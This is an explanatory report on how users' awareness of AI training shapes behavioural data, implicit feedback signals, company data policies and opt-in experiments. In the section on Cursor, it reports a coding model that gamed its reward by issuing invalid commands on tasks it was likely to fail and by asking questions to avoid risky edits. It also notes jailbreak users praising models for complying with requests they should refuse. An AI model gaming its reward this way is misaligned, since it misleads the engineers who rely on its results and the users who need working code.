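Participants would have to believe the guarantees, and after a data exposure like Meta's, they might not trust a promise that no person will see the recordings. They would also need something to lose. Someone who spends five minutes sorting pictures online is not at risk of losing a job to the AI, so the experiment would work best in a real workplace, though employees there might not be able to refuse freely. If Meta brings its programme back as an optional one, it could offer different guarantees to different offices and count how many people join at each.

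## Whether changed behaviour spoils the data or improves them

People who steer a feed, stop uploading photographs or reject stingy offers produce different data than they otherwise would. Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume such data are unbiased. But whether data are biased depends on what someone wants to learn from them. A company may want to know what people do unprompted, what they would choose on reflection, or what they want the system to do. The same change in behaviour can spoil the data for one of these purposes and improve them for another.

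### What the system was meant to learn

Treiman's example of people driving extra carefully while training a car shows the difference. Suppose a driver in St. Louis usually goes through short yellow lights, but stops at them while a car is learning from her.

Her stops are errors if the engineers want to predict what drivers do. A car trained on them will predict that the driver behind it will stop too, and may brake in front of someone who is about to speed up. But if the engineers want to know how people would like a self-driving car to behave, her stops are informative, whereas her ordinary driving may reflect only that she was late for work.

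It is harder to tell from her stops what she would choose on reflection, because she may have thought about it and decided that stopping is safer, or she may just want to look like a good driver.

A self-driving car has to predict other drivers and choose its own manoeuvres, so its engineers need data on how people usually drive and on how people think the car should drive. If they corrected the records to remove a driver's extra care, they would improve the predictions but lose what the driver was trying to tell them.

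Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between three roles for annotators, the people who judge a chatbot's answers so that it can learn from their judgements. They may be applying the designers' views to new cases, giving evidence about some fact (including what the public thinks), or exercising authority over what the system does. Each role calls for a different question. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks for a decision and deliberately makes annotators aware of the training. Disagreement is noise if the annotators are all guessing what the designers think, but a finding if they represent a divided public. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate purposes.

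Knowing that their answers train an AI can't give people a view they don't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators' verdicts aren't necessarily right, but a company should check that people give the same answer when asked again before it treats their answers as instructions.

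### Teaching and acting

People may act differently when they want to tell a system something than when they just want to get a task done. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook washes her hands after touching the raw meat, but if she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure the beginner sees her do it. A teacher picks actions for what they convey. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, because a beginner who saw only 2s would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

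In their model, a teacher with a particular goal in mind chooses each possible demonstration with a probability proportional to

P(learner infers the goal | demonstration)^α,

where α measures how hard she tries to be clear. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she settles on the clearest demonstration.

The researchers tested the model by asking people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half of the participants only had to cross. The others learned that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These teachers took detours through several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over the safe tiles. A standard algorithm that infers goals from behaviour learned the value of the tiles better from the teachers than from the people who simply crossed.

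An algorithm that only copied the teachers' moves would have learned to wander in circles. Teaching therefore helps a system that works out people's goals but can mislead one that imitates their actions, such as the algorithm that learned from the dictators in Frankfurt.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she pursues them efficiently and ignores the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced this with a game played by a person and a robot. Both get the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot can find out only by watching her, so she has a reason to teach.

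In one of their examples, the person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. With θ for how much she values a paperclip, the payoff is

θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples).

The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

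She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if she valued the two items exactly equally. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would therefore conclude, slightly wrongly, that θ was 0.5, but it would still make what she wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate, with 500 different sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game and found that the person gained more when the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But in both papers the person was a mathematical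 model.

### When the learner misjudges the person

Real learners may not know whether a person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a learner to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that she isn't. They call a learner "literal" if it assumes that people act without trying to teach.

Their example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. If the robot starts out thinking the two rules equally likely and sees someone on the pavement, its conclusion depends on what it assumes about her. A literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, raises its probability that grass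 is forbidden to two-thirds. A robot that expects teaching becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was just walking, the second robot will be wrong one time in three. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, because it only learns less from her than it could.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pattern is general. With U for the shared payoff, and the person listed before the learner,

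U(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaches, literal) ≥ U(acts, literal) ≥ U(acts, expects teaching).

The first inequality holds because the learner that expects teaching responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher chose her actions to help a literal learner, so they help it at least as much as ordinary behaviour would. The third holds because the literal learner responds as well as possible to someone who isn't teaching. So a learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour never does worse than one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching, though the proof doesn't show how large the difference is.

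They then tried both kinds of learner on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal learner did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference could be due to chance. In theory it should have done worse. One reason it didn't is that people don't teach consistently. The model of teaching fitted better than the model of ordinary behaviour for only 70.0% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal learner was hardly affected. The learner that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two in the simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

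The participants believed they were teaching another person. People may teach an app differently, especially if they have wrong ideas about how it learns.

The proof also requires the person and the learner to want the same outcome, but a user and a company that maximises viewing time may want different ones. People who train a shared system may also want different things from each other. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers raters who exaggerate to pull a chatbot towards their own preferences. Suppose four people give an answer 4 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 7. Her honest rating would bring the average to 4.6, but a 10 brings it to 5.2. A literal learner has no protection against the fifth rater, who is teaching it to serve her at the others' expense.

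### Later tests of the asymmetry

Later research supports the first half of the ranking but is less clear about which learner to build. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), artificial learners consistently learned faster from artificial teachers than from demonstrators that only performed the task. A learner built to assume it was being taught, paired with a teacher, reached full accuracy twice as fast as a literal learner paired with an ordinary demonstrator. But the teacher and learner were both programs, so the learner's assumption was correct by design.

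Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the strongest case against literal learners. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left, and the person goes first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If the person wants A, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants B, either place will do. A literal robot that gives A a probability of b before her move, and then sees her put a block at the side, raises it to

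2b / (1 + b).

If b is below one-third, the result is below one-half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot also completes B, so she has no way to correct it. A robot that expects teaching avoids this problem. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because that could only mean B, so a block at the side means A.

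This example can also test Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose that one person in five wants A, that both robots start from that figure, and that people who want B and aren't teaching choose at random between the two places. The robots would then build the right shape this often:

| | Person just builds | Person teaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

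The percentages match the ranking, but they don't show who is affected by the mistakes. The literal robot fails everyone who wants A, whatever they do. The other robot fails people who want B and happen to put their block at the side, but they can learn to put it on top next time. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good reason to expect people to teach a system if they use it repeatedly and can see how it responds. However, the result holds only for tasks in which people can signal every goal clearly and without extra effort, and the researchers tested it by calculation, without human participants.

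### Impulsive and considered preferences

Even people who have never thought about training may behave in ways that don't reflect what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

In their model, an impulsive side of the user reacts first to each item. If the item appeals to it, she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. With v for the average value of a video she wants to see and W for the value of what she could be doing instead, her expected benefit from a session is

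(v − W) × (videos she wants to see) − W × (further videos she watches on impulse).

In an invented example, v = 1.5 and W = 1. If she watches five videos and wants to see them all, she gains 2.5. The platform then changes its feed and her sessions grow to seven videos. If the new feed is better and she wants to see all seven, she gains 3.5. If she still wants only five and watches two more on impulse, she gains 0.5. The platform records seven videos in both cases. With a third impulsive video, she would lose 0.5 by opening the app, so she would stop using it. The platform's engagement would rise steadily and then collapse.

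Knowing that their behaviour trains an algorithm could improve such data if it led people to act on their considered preferences. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that she deliberately swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer of them. Those swipes would mislead a platform that wants to predict what holds her attention, but they are better evidence of what she wants in her feed than her unguarded viewing is. Awareness may not help much, though, if people act on impulse before they have time to think about training. A platform could test this by asking users the next day which videos they were glad to have watched, and checking whether informed users' behaviour matched their answers more closely than uninformed users' behaviour did.

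Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to detect impulsive use, including surveys, questions about how much time people meant to spend, and prompts to take a break. If many users leave as soon as a break is suggested, impulse was probably keeping them there. Platforms can also count visits as well as time, because people decide deliberately whether to open the app. Minimising regret alone is a poor goal, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

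### An average that describes neither group

A company that ignores awareness may end up with a figure that suits none of its purposes. In an invented example, 80% of users don't know that their choices train a model, and they accept a certain offer with probability 0.6. The other 20% know, and accept it with probability 0.4. A model trained on everyone learns

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

This is too low for the unaware users and too high for the aware ones. It is correct as an average for the whole population only while the share of aware users stays the same. If news coverage raises that share to half, acceptance falls to 0.5, and the company may mistake the increase in awareness for a change in people's tastes.

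*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects people's judgements but never reaches the model. It proposes estimating a range of values for each option instead of one, since a wide range can reveal that something is missing. In this example, the hidden context would be hard to detect. If each user made one decision, the data would look exactly as if everyone accepted with probability 0.56. If each made two, 32.0% would accept both times, compared with 31.4% if everyone had that same probability.

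If the company records who is aware, the model can learn separate acceptance probabilities, 0.6 for unaware users and 0.4 for aware ones. The company can then use 0.6 to predict unaware users, combine the two figures to forecast what will happen as awareness spreads, and consider whether 0.4 reflects what people want the system to learn. But it still won't know why the probabilities differ. People who know about training may be more suspicious of offers in general. If they would have accepted with probability 0.45 without knowing about the training, awareness accounts for only a quarter of the difference.

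### Recording, comparing and modelling

The easiest remedy is to record what the company told each user and when, since this is very hard to reconstruct later. The record won't fully show what users knew, because some people will ignore a notice and others will learn about the training from a friend.

Comparing informed with uninformed users gives better evidence if the company decides at random who sees the notice, as Cen and colleagues did with their instructions about the music player. Suppose acceptance is 0.60 without the notice and 0.55 with it, and only a quarter of those who see it take it in. If the notice has no effect on the rest, its effect on those who took it in is

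(0.55 − 0.60) / 0.25 = −0.2.

The company would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone took in the notice, about 100 per group would be enough. The company should use a separate group to estimate the share of people who take in the notice, because asking people about a notice draws their attention to it. It also needs people who have never been told that their behaviour is training an AI, since players in the fairness experiments kept rejecting low offers after the training had ended.

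The comparison measures how much awareness changes behaviour, but it can't show which behaviour the company should learn from. Its result also applies only to the algorithm in use at the time, because people who steer may behave differently under another one.

Modelling the teaching is the most ambitious remedy and the riskiest. Milli and Dragan gave their learner a more accurate model of people, one that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, and it did no better. They point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring goals. Their proof uses a small dataset that could describe nine viewers, of whom three dislike a programme and six like it. One of the three and two of the six stop halfway. A model that has these rates right but assumes that likes and dislikes are equally common gives even odds that a viewer who stops halfway is a fan. A model that makes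 the same assumption but doubles the rate at which fans stop halfway gives odds of two to one, which is correct. It gets the right answer because its two errors cancel out, so the example is a reason not to judge a model by its predictions alone, but not a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging. It proves that a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the goals inferred, but in its experiments more accurate models consistently produced better inferences. Allowing for people's mistakes also helps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), theoretical work has found that methods which assume people act perfectly can't tolerate any error in that assumption, while methods based on a common model of noisy choice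 can tolerate a fairly wide range of errors in the model.

For most companies, a literal learner combined with a record of what each user was told is the safer starting point. Treating behaviour as deliberate teaching makes more sense when people know which actions count and can see how the system interprets them. Milli and Dragan also suggest helping people teach better, by building simpler systems that are easier to teach. The music experiment suggests that people's teaching can be influenced, since a short description of the algorithm was enough to change which buttons they used.

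## Learning from signals that users have not been told about

Before a company can compare informed with uninformed users, it has to know which signals it has told them about. A code editor can learn from a suggestion that a programmer deletes just to fix her code, and a chatbot can learn from a question that someone repeats just to get an answer. Most large developers disclose somewhere that they train on conversations, but about half of the people in two surveys didn't know even that.

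### What counts as an unannounced signal

An unannounced signal is an implicit signal that a company uses for training without having told the user in terms she would notice. One way to check whether the company has told her is to ask whether someone who uses the product normally, without looking for the information, would come across a statement that this kind of behaviour trains the system. Because the test concerns what the company did rather than what a particular user knows, a user who dismisses a clear notice unread has still been told, and one who only guesses correctly has not.

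A sentence deep in a privacy policy fails this test. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from six American developers and repeatedly found practices in help pages and product notices that the main privacy policies left out. OpenAI's practices were spread over six documents. Journalists and regulators can read such pages, but ordinary users rarely do, so the pages can hardly affect users' behaviour. Amazon left AI training out of its privacy policy but told users, in a notice in its Nova chatbot, that it might keep their interactions to improve its AI models. Users are more likely to see that notice, although the word "interactions" doesn't tell them which behaviour it covers.

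A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, but companies can collect other data along with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a setting called Keep Activity, which lets Google train on a user's chats. If she has turned it off and then sends feedback about one answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats. Engineers who use those chats only to understand her complaint are treating them as context. If they also take a question she rephrased as a complaint about an earlier answer, they are using an implicit signal, and it is unannounced unless Google told her about it on the feedback form.

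Viewing time is harder to classify because many people are partly aware that platforms learn from it, like the TikTok users who steer their feeds by choosing what to watch. If a platform has never prominently told users this, the signal is still unannounced, but their viewing is no longer unguarded. Meta has announced its use of another implicit signal more clearly. On 16 December 2025, it began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements (Meta, 2025), and Vice reports that it notified users in its apps and by email.

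A system can also infer annoyance from wording. Suppose a chatbot company has told a user that it trains on conversations, but not that it treats signs of displeasure as ratings. When she types "no, that's wrong", she is talking to the chatbot, not rating it. She probably expects a model to learn from her text, but not another program to score her mood. She might leave out her address because she knows her text is training data, but if she also knew that her displeasure counted as a rating, she might complain more, or more politely.

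### How behaviour becomes a training target

The table shows how engineers usually interpret some common signals, and why they can be wrong.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a code suggestion | The suggestion was good | Correcting it is quicker than typing |
| Undoes or rewrites the code | The suggestion was bad | The programmer changed her plan |
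| Rephrases a question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Stops replying | The conversation was poor | She got what she needed |
| Writes in an annoyed tone | The answer was bad | She was already annoyed |
| Frowns while watching a robot | The robot made a mistake | She is concentrating |

Engineers can use tone as feedback by having a language model read the user's next message. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model classifies that message as positive, neutral or negative feedback on what it did before. Its instructions count words such as "no" and "undo" as signs of negative feedback, and moving on to the next stage as positive. The model is also instructed to lean towards "negative" if a message sounds neutral, so a terse user may produce more negative labels than a chatty one.

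Whether people keep talking is easier to record, but training on it can reward the wrong responses. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several such signals. Favouring responses likely to lead to long conversations beat the baseline by 12 points in annotators' judgements. Favouring responses likely to get any reply at all produced the most controversial messages, possibly because they provoked people into answering. A signal that combined joy with length cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

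Robotics researchers have also tried to infer how well a robot is doing from the facial expressions of people watching it. This feedback is far less deliberate than pressing a button, and harder to withhold, because people can't easily hide every reaction.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of learning from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and she accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains this model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

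The engineers wanted the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. With p for the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15 on average, and the model should show it. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The engineers chose the two rewards to set this threshold, not to measure how much a bad suggestion bothers anyone. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

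This form of reinforcement learning requires responses to the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh data. In 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

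*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version and releases it if it does well. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

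Training also taught Composer to exploit gaps in the reward. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This stopped when the engineers began counting those examples as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers changed the reward.

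Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. But a user who saw Composer ask more questions could reasonably have thought it was being careful, and she could hardly have reported that it was exploiting a reward she didn't know existed. The engineers found the problem through their own monitoring. Cursor described these signals on its research blog, but few programmers are likely to read it, so the blog alone doesn't amount to telling users.

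### Training a model and measuring a product

Companies also use the same behaviour to measure how well a product works. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one feature of its programming assistant, Copilot. It tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests and tracks how often people accept or hide the suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model increased accepted and retained characters by 20%. A signal used only for measurement is not an unannounced signal, because nobody trains a model on it.

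The difference between measuring users and training on their behaviour is partly one of degree. If GitHub tests 32 models and releases the one whose suggestions people accept most, users have influenced the product. But choosing one of 32 models conveys at most five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers, while training on every acceptance can convey far more. Users can therefore teach a system much less if it only measures them, and a programmer has little reason to change which suggestions she accepts.

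A company can start training on a signal it already uses for measurement without changing anything users see, because both uses draw on the same log. Some permissions cover both. Business customers who share data with OpenAI use a single opt-in to let it identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models and inform the models' training. If a model is then rewarded when users accept its output, and the company also measures success by how often they accept it, a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of a better product, as with viewing time at Kuaishou.

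### Noise in chatbot conversations

Feedback in conversation is harder to identify than a programmer's acceptance of a suggestion. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback (such as rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake), or no feedback.

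Feedback made up more than half of the messages later in conversations, and most of it was negative. But two people labelling the same messages often chose different categories, with agreement of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled only 49% of the messages correctly.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also less well written. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to answer requests it should refuse (jailbreaking) and praised it when it complied. A company that rewarded its model for all praise would therefore sometimes reward it for breaking the company's rules.

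Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on such feedback. Reinforcing praised answers and discouraging criticised ones gave mixed results on WildBench, a test with long, complex requests. The score of the model trained on LMSYS data fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while that of the model trained on WildChat data rose from −19.0 to 11.7.

The researchers also tried to use what the complaints said. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either using the complaint or working from the original question alone, and then trained the small models on the rewritten answers. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worsened results in all four on WildBench. One possible explanation is that complaints teach a model to guess at what people left unsaid, which is unhelpful when a request is already detailed and clear.

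Today's models would probably classify the messages more accurately than GPT-4o-mini did. But even if every message were classified correctly, praise for a jailbroken answer would not be evidence that the answer was good. The WildChat users had also agreed to share their conversations, and the LMSYS users had come to judge models, so neither group shows how people give feedback when they haven't been told that it counts.

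### Developers' stated policies

The main developers generally train on consumers' conversations by default and exclude business customers. The table summarises their terms for personal accounts, based on the companies' own pages and two independent checks.

| Product | What the company may train on | How a user can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Conversations and other content | Opt out, or use temporary chats |
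| Claude (Anthropic) | Chats and coding sessions | Turn off the setting, or use incognito chats |
| Gemini (Google) | Saved activity, including chats, uploads and product usage | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Conversation activity | Opt out |
| Meta AI | Messages people share with its AI features | No opt-out |
| GitHub Copilot | Prompts, accepted or modified outputs, navigation patterns, ratings | Opt out |

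The policies mostly cover what people write rather than what a company infers from how they behave. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train on users' "content" but lists no behavioural signals. Microsoft refers to "conversation activity". Neither page makes clear whether rephrasing a question or abandoning a chat affects training. The companies may not use those signals, but the wording would allow them to start without an obvious change to the policies.

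GitHub is more specific about the data it uses. On 24 April 2026, it began training on data from personal Copilot plans unless users opted out, and its announcement says this data includes the outputs they accept or modify and how they move around a project. A programmer who read it would know that her edits can be used for training, but she might still misunderstand how GitHub treats private projects. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the company doesn't train on a private project's stored contents, but may train on prompts and pieces of code from her use of Copilot in that project.

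Opting out doesn't always cover every chat or every use. At OpenAI it applies to new conversations. Google's settings don't stop it from using chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists user feedback and safety review flags as two other ways an ordinary user's chats can reach training.

Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025) says the company may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. PolitiFact found that month that Meta did not train on private messages, but that users couldn't opt out of the training it did do. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Facebook's December policy covers the actions people request from the AI and the feedback they give it, as well as their prompts.

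Companies and outside reviewers can describe the same policy differently. Anthropic writes that it uses chats if people "choose to allow" it. King and colleagues classify this as training by default, because Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it was switching from opt-in to opt-out. They conclude that all six developers appear to train on chats by default, although for Amazon they had to rely on the notice in its chatbot. Policies change quickly, and apart from Anthropic's switch, their review describes policies as of May 2025.

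### What users believe

Many users don't know that their conversations can train a model. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 53.8% did not know whether their data could improve a model, 35.8% knew it could, and 10.5% believed it was not used. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

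Two years later, in June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found that a similar share, 53%, did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% said they were uncomfortable with this training. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and offers its own chatbot service, so it has an interest in such results. The survey also included people who don't use AI, so comparing it with the earlier survey can't show whether awareness has changed.

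People who know about training may still misunderstand their choices. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites earlier research in which many participants misunderstood what opting out or deleting their data would do. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media, including one from someone who had just learned that a company had been training on their posts and comments for two years. Another person planned to leave an email provider they had used for 20 years. These complaints can't show how common such discoveries are, since people who don't mind have little reason to post.

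Both surveys asked about training on conversations or data in general, not about particular signals. Someone who doesn't know that her chats train a model can hardly know that her tone does, so the 35.8% in the British survey is probably an upper limit on how many of those users knew about any one signal. To measure this directly, researchers could show people a list of actions, such as rephrasing a question, closing a chat and deleting suggested code, and ask which ones train the product. The list should include some actions that the company doesn't use, because otherwise someone who ticked every box out of suspicion would look well informed.

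## What notices and opt-in screens do to behaviour

If half of chatbot users don't know that their conversations can train a model, a company could tell them and ask for their permission, but asking can change the data it collects. In two experiments from 2026, people behaved differently after a notice about AI training only if they read it, and most chose not to read it. Default settings, which apply when a user makes no choice, can have a much larger effect on whose data a company gets.

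### Three ways in which asking can change the data

Suppose the app Ana uses to play the ultimatum game adds a consent screen for training an AI on her choices. She can agree, decline or open a page of details.

The people who agree may differ from those who decline. This selection effect can distort the data even if nobody behaves any differently. With c for the share who agree, A for the average behaviour of those who agree and R for the average of those who refuse, the whole population's average is cA + (1 − c)R, but the company sees only A. Its error is

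A − [cA + (1 − c)R] = (1 − c)(A − R).

If people who agree would accept a $2 offer 60% of the time and people who refuse would accept it 40% of the time, a company with data only from those who agree overestimates acceptance by 2 percentage points when 90% agree and by 18 points when 10% agree.

Ana may also agree and then play differently because she knows about the training. Or she may change her behaviour only after reading the details, for example because she learns that the AI will later make offers to other people.

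These effects can combine, because what people read may influence whether they agree. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people different information about the risk that a personalised AI service would leak their data. Vague information about the chance of a leak put people off more than a known risk did. In a survey experiment described in *Labor as Capital*, workers who received information about how employers can turn records of work into AI systems said they were more likely to refuse monitoring or withhold documentation. These were only stated intentions, and refusing a real employer is harder, as Meta's staff found. Still, a company that explains itself more fully may end up with a different group of volunteers.

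### The opt-in experiments

Treiman and colleagues designed the experiments in *Opting In?* to separate the effects of consent, awareness and reading. As in the earlier studies, participants accepted or rejected offers in the ultimatum game. Some heard nothing about AI training. The first experiment varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

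Most players opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like players who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Therefore, neither giving permission nor just knowing that training was taking place had much visible effect on behaviour.

The second experiment compared brief notices with detailed ones. Players spent about as long reading either kind, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. Those shown the detailed notices must have skimmed them or stopped early, so the extra detail probably reached few of them. The result is therefore good evidence that a company can't inform people better just by writing more, but weaker evidence that the details themselves don't matter.

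### Whether reading caused the change

Reading was optional in the first experiment, so the people who chose to read may already have been stricter about fairness than those who didn't. Someone who cares how a stranger splits $10 may also care what an AI does with her data.

The non-readers' behaviour offers a partial check on whether reading the details has an effect. Suppose players who are told nothing about training reject 50% of unfair offers, while a quarter of informed players read the details and reject 70%. If reading has no effect, a quarter of the uninformed players must also reject 70%, so the other three-quarters must reject about 43% to bring the average to 50%. The informed non-readers are the same kind of people as those three-quarters, so they should also reject about 43%.

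Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers behaved much like the players who had heard nothing, which counts against the idea that readers already differed from non-readers. That idea predicts a gap between non-readers and the players who had heard nothing, but an experiment could easily miss a gap of 7 points, and the expected gap shrinks to about 2 points if only a tenth of players read. Knowing about the training could also have made the non-readers slightly stricter and hidden the gap.

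Comparing everyone who could read the details with everyone who couldn't would be more reliable, because the researchers decided who had the option. If reading changes behaviour, the first group should reject more unfair offers on average, even though most of its members skipped the text. If readers are just stricter people, both groups contain the same share of them, and the group averages should match. But people who skip the text dilute the effect. If a quarter of players read it and reading shifts behaviour by 0.6 standard deviations, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

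People spent similar amounts of time reading the shorter and longer notices, so the experiment on length can't separate the effect of reading from differences between people who read more and people who read less. If length had changed how much people read, the researchers could have checked whether their behaviour changed too.

In a direct test, everyone would play a dozen rounds before any mention of training, to measure how strict each person was at the start. The researchers would then require a random half to read the explanation and pass a short quiz on it. That quiz might suggest to players what the researchers were interested in, so the other half should take a quiz on something unrelated.

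The earlier experiments are the best evidence that information about training can change behaviour by itself. The researchers chose which players received it, so differences in character can't explain why informed players rejected more unfair offers. It is uncertain how much of the 2026 gap between readers and non-readers has the same cause.

### Why the earlier players changed without choosing to read

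Players in the earlier experiments changed their behaviour when they learned about the training, but the non-readers in 2026 also knew about it and did not change theirs. This may be because the 2023 players saw a reminder in every round.

The researchers also told the earlier players who would later face the AI, which the non-readers of 2026 may not have known.

The reminder is the more likely explanation, since players rejected more low offers even when they knew that nobody in the study would meet the AI. Reading a page of details and seeing a reminder in each round may both make people think about the training while they decide.

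An experiment could test whether a reminder alone changes behaviour by giving some non-readers a reminder in every round and others none. If it does, an app that shows a small training symbol beside its "like" button will change behaviour more than one that explains everything once at sign-up. If it doesn't, people act differently only when they know what the AI will do.

### How little people take in

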